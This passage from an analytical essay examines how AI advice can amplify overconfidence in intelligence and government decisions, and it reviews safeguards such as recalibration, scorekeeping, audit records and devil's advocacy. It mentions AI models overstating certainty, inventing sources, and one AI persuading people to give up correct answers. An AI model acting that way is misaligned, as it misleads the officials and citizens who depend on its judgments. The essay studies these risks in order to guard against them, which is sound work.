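Recalibration also changes the number a model produces, but it brings the number closer to the truth, whereas exaggerating a calibrated forecast moves it further away. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered advice can mislead users, and they don't propose it for practical use. They defend the idea by arguing that people have poor intuitions about probability, so a higher number may help them understand the AI's confidence. Nizri and colleagues could argue similarly that if 91% feels like 80% to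 people, showing 91% gives them the right impression.

That argument works only for readers who respond like the average participant. Someone who takes the screen at face value will be 20 points too sure if it shows 90% instead of 70%. She may then copy the figure into a briefing, where the next reader can't tell that a designer raised it. Users may also notice that the figures are inflated. In the experiment with colored dots, people who got immediate feedback learned within 50 rounds to discount an overconfident AI. Vodrahalli's participants got no feedback on individual questions, and the study didn't examine how people adapt over time.

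An interface that shows an official 60% confidence when the AI's record supports 70% may make her more modest, but it also hides evidence from her when she has to answer for the decision. A training exercise could openly use understated figures, since nobody would act on them.

An honest alternative is to leave the number unchanged and show the system's record, such as "80 of this system's last 120 forecasts near 66% came true". But the 40 misses might make some officials less willing to rely on the system, as the model's errors did with participants in Dietvorst's experiments.

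### What analysts need from these displays

Intelligence analysts might respond differently from people judging meals or incomes. In a July 2025 report for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, Dreslin and Baweja say it remains unclear how analysts interpret and use the uncertainty that AI systems express. They propose to interview analysts at four national laboratories, show them AI outputs that present uncertainty in different formats, and ask how they would use each one. They had not begun the interviews when the report came out, so it has no findings of its own.

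Dreslin and Baweja review a 2025 study by Dhami and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to probabilities in words than to visual displays, but interpreted every format inconsistently. In another study they review, when a task was complex and uncertain, as forecasting a ceasefire is, people relied on AI more and were worse at judging when to rely on it. Dreslin and Baweja conclude that people benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain. This agrees with Duke's finding that readers understood an analyst's low confidence better when they knew the reason for it.

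Interviews can reveal that analysts misread a chart or need a figure the screen doesn't show. They are less useful for choosing between designs, because analysts may prefer the design that leads them to follow wrong advice more often. Buçinca's participants tended to prefer such designs. Dreslin and Baweja suggest a later controlled experiment comparing how formats affect trust, reliance and accuracy. To measure overconfidence, researchers would also have to ask analysts how sure they are of their own conclusions.

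## Institutional procedures that keep confidence in check

A screen's design affects only the person looking at it, but a forecast about a ceasefire may pass through an analyst's draft, two reviewers and a morning briefing before it reaches the official at the border. Someone can add or remove certainty at each step. The argument that AI advice amplifies overconfidence holds only if no procedure along the way catches that overconfidence.

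Researchers have tested a few procedures that might keep confidence in check. Brief calibration training, such as the two-minute text in Friedman's survey, made people less sure of themselves. Hearing two AIs argue opposite sides of a question improved people's judgments in two experiments. Much of the advice on using AI in intelligence work, by contrast, comes from interviews, exercises and practitioners' opinions.

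### What senior British officials wanted to know

Between June 2023 and January 2024, the Alan Turing Institute studied how analysts should present intelligence that AI had helped produce. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for senior officials and ministers, commissioned the work with the intelligence agency GCHQ. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws mainly on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials, and on an exercise with 16 senior officials. The exercise concerned election security and used invented results from an imaginary AI classifier.

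The senior officials examined the AI's results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. None were comfortable relying on a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm its findings. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would use its results to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes action. A minority asked about the system's past use, technical evaluation and training.

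This caution counts against the premise that people take on an AI's certainty. It also fits the earlier finding that US national security professionals gave little weight to advice of any kind. But the British officials knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. They also knew that the results came from AI. The people interviewed generally thought most finished reports need only state that AI had played a part, because the analyst would already have allowed for its limitations. A minister reading such a report would have much less detail to question than the officials did.

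Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- standard wording for the limitations of AI, and guidance on when to mention its use
- reports that anyone can understand, with technical details available on request
- a review of what training analysts need
- basic training for decision-makers
- short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions
- a formal accreditation program for AI systems

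The study didn't test whether any of these measures improves judgment. Accreditation looks the most useful, because someone would have to examine each system before analysts relied on it. But the proposed minimum requirements cover robustness, security, transparency and bias but not calibration, so an overconfident system could meet all of them.

The training and briefings could increase overconfidence. One aim of the training is to build decision-makers' trust, which helps only if the AI deserves more trust than it gets. The most confident officials may also skip an optional briefing. Hughes and colleagues expect that briefings may become unnecessary as officials grow comfortable with AI, but officials can grow comfortable with a system that hasn't improved.

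The study also proposes that analysts combine a model's accuracy and consistency into one rating, which would affect both the probability term and the statement of analytic confidence. A reader could then count the same weakness twice, as can happen with "likely, with low confidence".

### The CIA's AI-written report

On April 9, 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous". Neither Defense One nor Semafor reports what the report was about, who its readers were or whether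 its judgments proved correct. The announcement is therefore evidence that the CIA is willing to let AI write a report, but not that the AI's confidence was justified.

Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their text and compare drafts with the agency's standards. He said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But key judgments are an assessment's main conclusions, and they normally state how likely each one is. If an AI drafts them, it makes the first choice between "likely" and "very likely". The analyst can change the word, but she may not have formed her own estimate to compare it with.

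She may also give the draft too much weight because it sounds authoritative, especially when she is short of time. Her reviewer then sees a coherent argument and can't tell whether she worked it out or just accepted it. These are plausible risks rather than measured effects on analysts, although Steyvers and colleagues found that longer AI explanations increased people's trust without helping them recognize wrong answers.

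In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes CIA Director John Ratcliffe as saying that the agency "simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach". Correcting course depends on noticing errors, and overconfidence is harder to notice than a crashed program. No one can tell that a forecast was 20 points too confident unless someone wrote down the probability and later checked a series of such forecasts against outcomes.

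### Applying ICD 203 to AI-written analysis

US intelligence agencies already have standards they could apply to an AI's draft. ICD 203, the directive that contains the official probability scale, also lists nine standards for sound analysis. One requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and another requires them to consider alternatives. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, works out what an AI tool would have to do to meet these two.

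In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. An AI that writes only that the suspect "drove evasively" has replaced the evidence with an interpretation. To meet the standards, it would have to report what the team saw, cite the source, and then explain why this might be an attempt to avoid surveillance. It would also have to offer plausible alternatives and explain why it found them less convincing. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the AI would have to revise its conclusion.

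These requirements address the premise that the AI overstates its certainty, because stating an assumption can reveal that a forecast is too confident. Suppose a ceasefire has a 90% chance of holding if the rebel leaders control their troops, and a 40% chance if they don't. An AI that takes their control for granted will forecast 90%. If there is only an 80% chance that they have control, the forecast should be

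$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 80\%.$$

The citations also make checking easier, which should reduce automation bias. But a report can separate evidence from judgment, discuss alternatives and still assign a 95% probability to something that deserves 70%. One of the nine standards requires accurate judgments, but nobody can apply it to a forecast until the outcome is known.

Even checking the other standards is difficult. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, intelligence staff from a US Air Force wing say that how to verify a language model's compliance is an open question. They point out that a model can invent sources and give different answers to the same question. A reviewer could at least ask the model the question ten times. If the forecasts ranged from 60% to 90%, reporting only the highest would be misleading.

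A December 2024 standard on open-source intelligence already covers how US intelligence officers cite material from AI systems, according to Federal News Network. The rules on bias are less complete, because ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* leaves analytic bias to ICD 203, which McMahon notes doesn't explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. McMahon recommends updating ICD 203 to make clear that the human analyst remains responsible for the assessment.

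Human reviewers can also disagree about whether a report meets the standards. In February 2026, the director of the CIA (2026) ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised. The CIA had issued them as finished analysis, but a presidential advisory board that reviewed hundreds of reports from the past decade concluded that these 19 fell short of the standards and weren't politically independent. Whichever verdict was right, passing review is weak evidence that a report's probabilities are sound.

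### Keeping score of people and AI

Scoring forecasts against outcomes measures overconfidence directly. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a proposal by people who are building an AI-based intelligence team, recommends storing every judgment exactly as the analyst made it, along with the sources and the weight she gave them. The team would later calculate Brier scores and trace each error to a source or assumption. The writers claim only that this makes accuracy measurable, not that it makes analysts more accurate, and they acknowledge that their method has no long track record yet.

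They also overstate how new this is when they say accuracy can be measured for the first time in history. The Canadian office that Mandel and Barnes studied was recording numerical forecasts without AI in 2005, though AI could make the recording cheaper.

An institution should score its people and its AI on the same questions, with forecasts made at the same time. Suppose analysts forecast disputed events that happen half the time, while the AI forecasts rare events that happen 5% of the time. Simply forecasting those rates every time would earn a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 on the analysts' questions and about 0.05 on the AI's. The AI could therefore score far better than the analysts without being any better at forecasting.

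An institution can detect severe overconfidence from a small number of judgments. Suppose it reviews 20 judgments that an official made with 90% confidence and flags her if 15 or fewer were right. If she is right only 57% of the time, like the officials in Friedman's survey, it will flag her about 97% of the time. It would flag a well-calibrated official only about 4% of the time.

Recording a probability takes a minute, but writing clear questions and deciding what happened take much longer. Some outcomes remain ambiguous, as some did for the Canadian forecasts. People can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. If managers punish bad scores, analysts may move their forecasts toward 50% even when they have good evidence.

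The same records let an institution correct the AI's overstated certainty before anyone sees the forecasts. One office should make the correction and label the result, so that analysts don't correct it again. It should also keep the original forecasts, so that it can update the correction formula. The formula may not fit a new model, and testing that model on old questions won't solve this, because its training data may include the answers. Even an unchanged model needs checking, since Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time.

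Institutions should also score decision-makers' judgments before giving calibration training, to check whether they are overconfident to begin with. Otherwise, an institution could train analysts who are already too cautious and make their calibration worse, as happened on one of Kelly and Mandel's tasks.

### Recording who changed a judgment after AI advice

An institution can use an audit record to test whether people take on the AI's certainty. For each judgment, the record would contain the person's own estimate, the AI's forecast, the model version, the prompt, and the final estimate with a reason for any change. The person would have to enter her estimate before seeing the AI's, as in the forced-check designs.

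An office can sometimes tell that AI advice has increased overconfidence before it knows the outcomes. Advice on yes-or-no questions changes accuracy only when it makes someone switch sides. Suppose an office records 200 judgments, and average confidence in the favored answer rises from 78% to 84% after people see the AI's forecasts. If people switched sides on only eight questions, accuracy can't have risen by more than 4 points, even if every switch corrected a mistake, so overconfidence must have grown by at least 2 points. If they had switched on 30, accuracy could have risen by as much as 15 points, and the office would need the outcomes to know whether overconfidence grew.

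The record could also reveal selective adherence, and the prompts could show whether analysts were asking leading questions. After an intelligence failure, investigators could find out whether the mistake began with the AI. They should also examine a sample of successes, because reviewing only failures would miss the cases in which AI advice helped.

The main weakness is that people can fill in the record dishonestly. An analyst can consult a chatbot on her phone, then type its answer as her own first estimate. An automatic log would still capture queries to the official system, but it wouldn't show how sure she was.

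Officials may also bypass the analyst. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, an opinion piece, AI platforms are beginning to let policymakers explore intelligence themselves instead of waiting for a finished report. An official who does this gets an answer that no analyst has reviewed. The institution would then need to record the official's estimates as well as its analysts', but the official may have little time or patience for that.

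### Requiring several hypotheses

Friedman's advice to divide the probability among several explanations addresses the overconfidence that people bring to a question, especially their bias toward false positives. If the official at the border had to fill in a form whose answers must total 100%, she would notice that her estimates of 60% for the ceasefire holding and 50% for its collapse add up to 110%. Scaling both down in proportion gives about 55% and 45%.

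An analyst's choice of hypotheses can also bias her estimates. Suppose the right probabilities are 60% that a ceasefire holds and 10% for each of four ways it could collapse. If she overestimates each item by 5 percentage points, her answers add up to 125%, and scaling them down to 100% leaves a 52% chance that the ceasefire holds. If she had listed "collapse" as one item and still overestimated each item by 5 points, she would have ended up at 59%, so splitting collapse into four items lowers her estimate without any new evidence.

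An AI can generate hypotheses in seconds, which saves effort but also makes it easy for an analyst to satisfy the rule by adding two weak alternatives to the explanation she already prefers. McMahon's requirement that the AI explain the weaknesses of each alternative would make this padding easier to spot. A reviewer could also ask the analyst what evidence would make each alternative the most likely one. If she can't answer for one of them, it probably isn't a serious alternative.

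### Appointing a devil's advocate

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, to catch overconfidence that has survived the rest of the process. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes an attempt to make this role a permanent part of US intelligence. On October 4, 1973, the agencies judged in a joint report that a major Arab-Israeli war was unlikely in the immediate future. The war began two days later. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Henry Kissinger that analysis needed some automatic challenge to the consensus.

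Colby's staff tried the idea at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, then spent most of the year on a proposal. They interviewed current and former managers, most of whom opposed a formal system. Some reports had deadlines too tight for it. Someone playing a role might take increasingly extreme positions, and colleagues would know the objections were artificial. One officer asked what policymakers could do with a dissenting view that the agencies had no reason to accept. Many preferred to have analysts and their supervisors question judgments at every stage.

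The agencies never adopted a formal system at that time, so Marchio's history records why managers resisted a devil's advocate but doesn't show whether one would have worked. The managers also had a stake in that question, since the system would have challenged their own reports. According to the proposal, the versions they found most acceptable were generally those least likely to have a real effect.

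The complaint about artificial objections is fair. As with an AI told to disagree, such objections help only if they raise facts that someone can check. Some of the managers thought formal challenge could be useful when the minority view, if correct, would have very serious consequences for the United States. This suggests reserving formal challenge for decisions it could change. Suppose the official will withdraw her troops only if the ceasefire is at least 90% likely to hold. If her estimate is 92%, one good objection could reverse the decision, but if it is 60%, she will keep the troops in place anyway, and her staff's time is better spent on other work.

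AI would remove much of the problem with deadlines. Some of Hughes and colleagues' interviewees suggested using it to challenge analysts' drafts and other models' output. An institution should have two AIs argue opposite sides, since a single AI can persuade people to abandon correct answers. The model that critiques a draft should be different from the one that wrote it. It may still miss the same mistakes because leading models' errors are correlated, so a person who knows the subject should also read the result.

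### A civilian agency with thousands of similar decisions

Scorekeeping should be easier for a civilian agency that decides thousands of similar cases than for officials facing a rare crisis. Suppose an AI advises staff at a benefits agency on disability claims, and the agency denies 1,000 claims that the AI recommended denying with 90% confidence. Two hundred claimants appeal, and 100 win.

The agency can't tell from the appeals whether the AI is overconfident. If all the other denials were correct, the AI was wrong 10% of the time and its confidence was justified, but if half of them were mistaken, it was wrong 50% of the time. People who are ill or can't get legal help may not appeal even when they have a strong case, so the agency can't assume a denial was correct because nobody appealed it. Mistaken approvals are even harder to find, because nobody who receives a benefit has a reason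 to appeal.

The agency could instead choose 400 decisions at random and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the AI's advice. If about 80% of the original decisions were right, the agency could use this sample to estimate the accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. At an hour per case, the review would take 400 hours, which is feasible for a large agency. The agency could then recalibrate the AI for each type of claim, and send the claims it handles badly to staff who work without it.

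Accurate numbers help only if decision-makers understand them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientific advisers gave British ministers advice that often relied on epidemiological models. According to Hughes and colleagues, the Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs. It would take little to teach leaders to read a probability before an emergency, but it is hard to teach them during one.

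### What an institution can still do in a fast crisis

Procedures differ in how much of the work an institution can finish before a crisis. The times below are rough estimates.

| Procedure | Work beforehand | Time during the crisis | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying ICD 203 | Agree on a format with cited sources | Minutes to hours | Reviewers check the format but not the sources |
| Scorekeeping | Collect months or years of outcomes | A minute per forecast | The outcome comes after the decision |
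| Recalibration | Fit a formula to the record | Seconds | The crisis is unlike anything in the record |
| Calibration training | Minutes to hours per person | None | General caution delays a justified action |
| Several hypotheses | Prepare a standard form | Up to an hour | People add weak alternatives to a favored one |
| Devil's advocate | Appoint a person or set up two AIs | Minutes with AI, hours with a person | Nobody has time to check the objections |
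| Audit record | Set up automatic logs | A minute per judgment | People skip entries or fill them in later |

If a crew has seconds to react, as the Patriot crews did, only training and recalibration can help. With a day to decide, the official at the border could use nearly all of these procedures, but she might feel too rushed to try. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital systems that reward speed gradually make it harder for analysts to hold back from firm conclusions, and that the harm rarely appears as an immediate error. *The Limits of Intuition*, published in War on the Rocks, disputes that analytic standards are too slow for fast military operations. Both pieces make arguments but don't test them. Their claims are compatible, because a standard can be usable under pressure and still be the first thing people drop.

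An institution could therefore decide in advance which steps to require. For a withdrawal that would be hard to reverse, the official might have to write down her own probability, see the AI's recalibrated forecast, and name the assumption most likely to be wrong. This would take about ten minutes. She could also set her threshold for withdrawing before she sees the forecast. Otherwise, she might see a forecast of 85% and persuade herself that 85% had always been enough.
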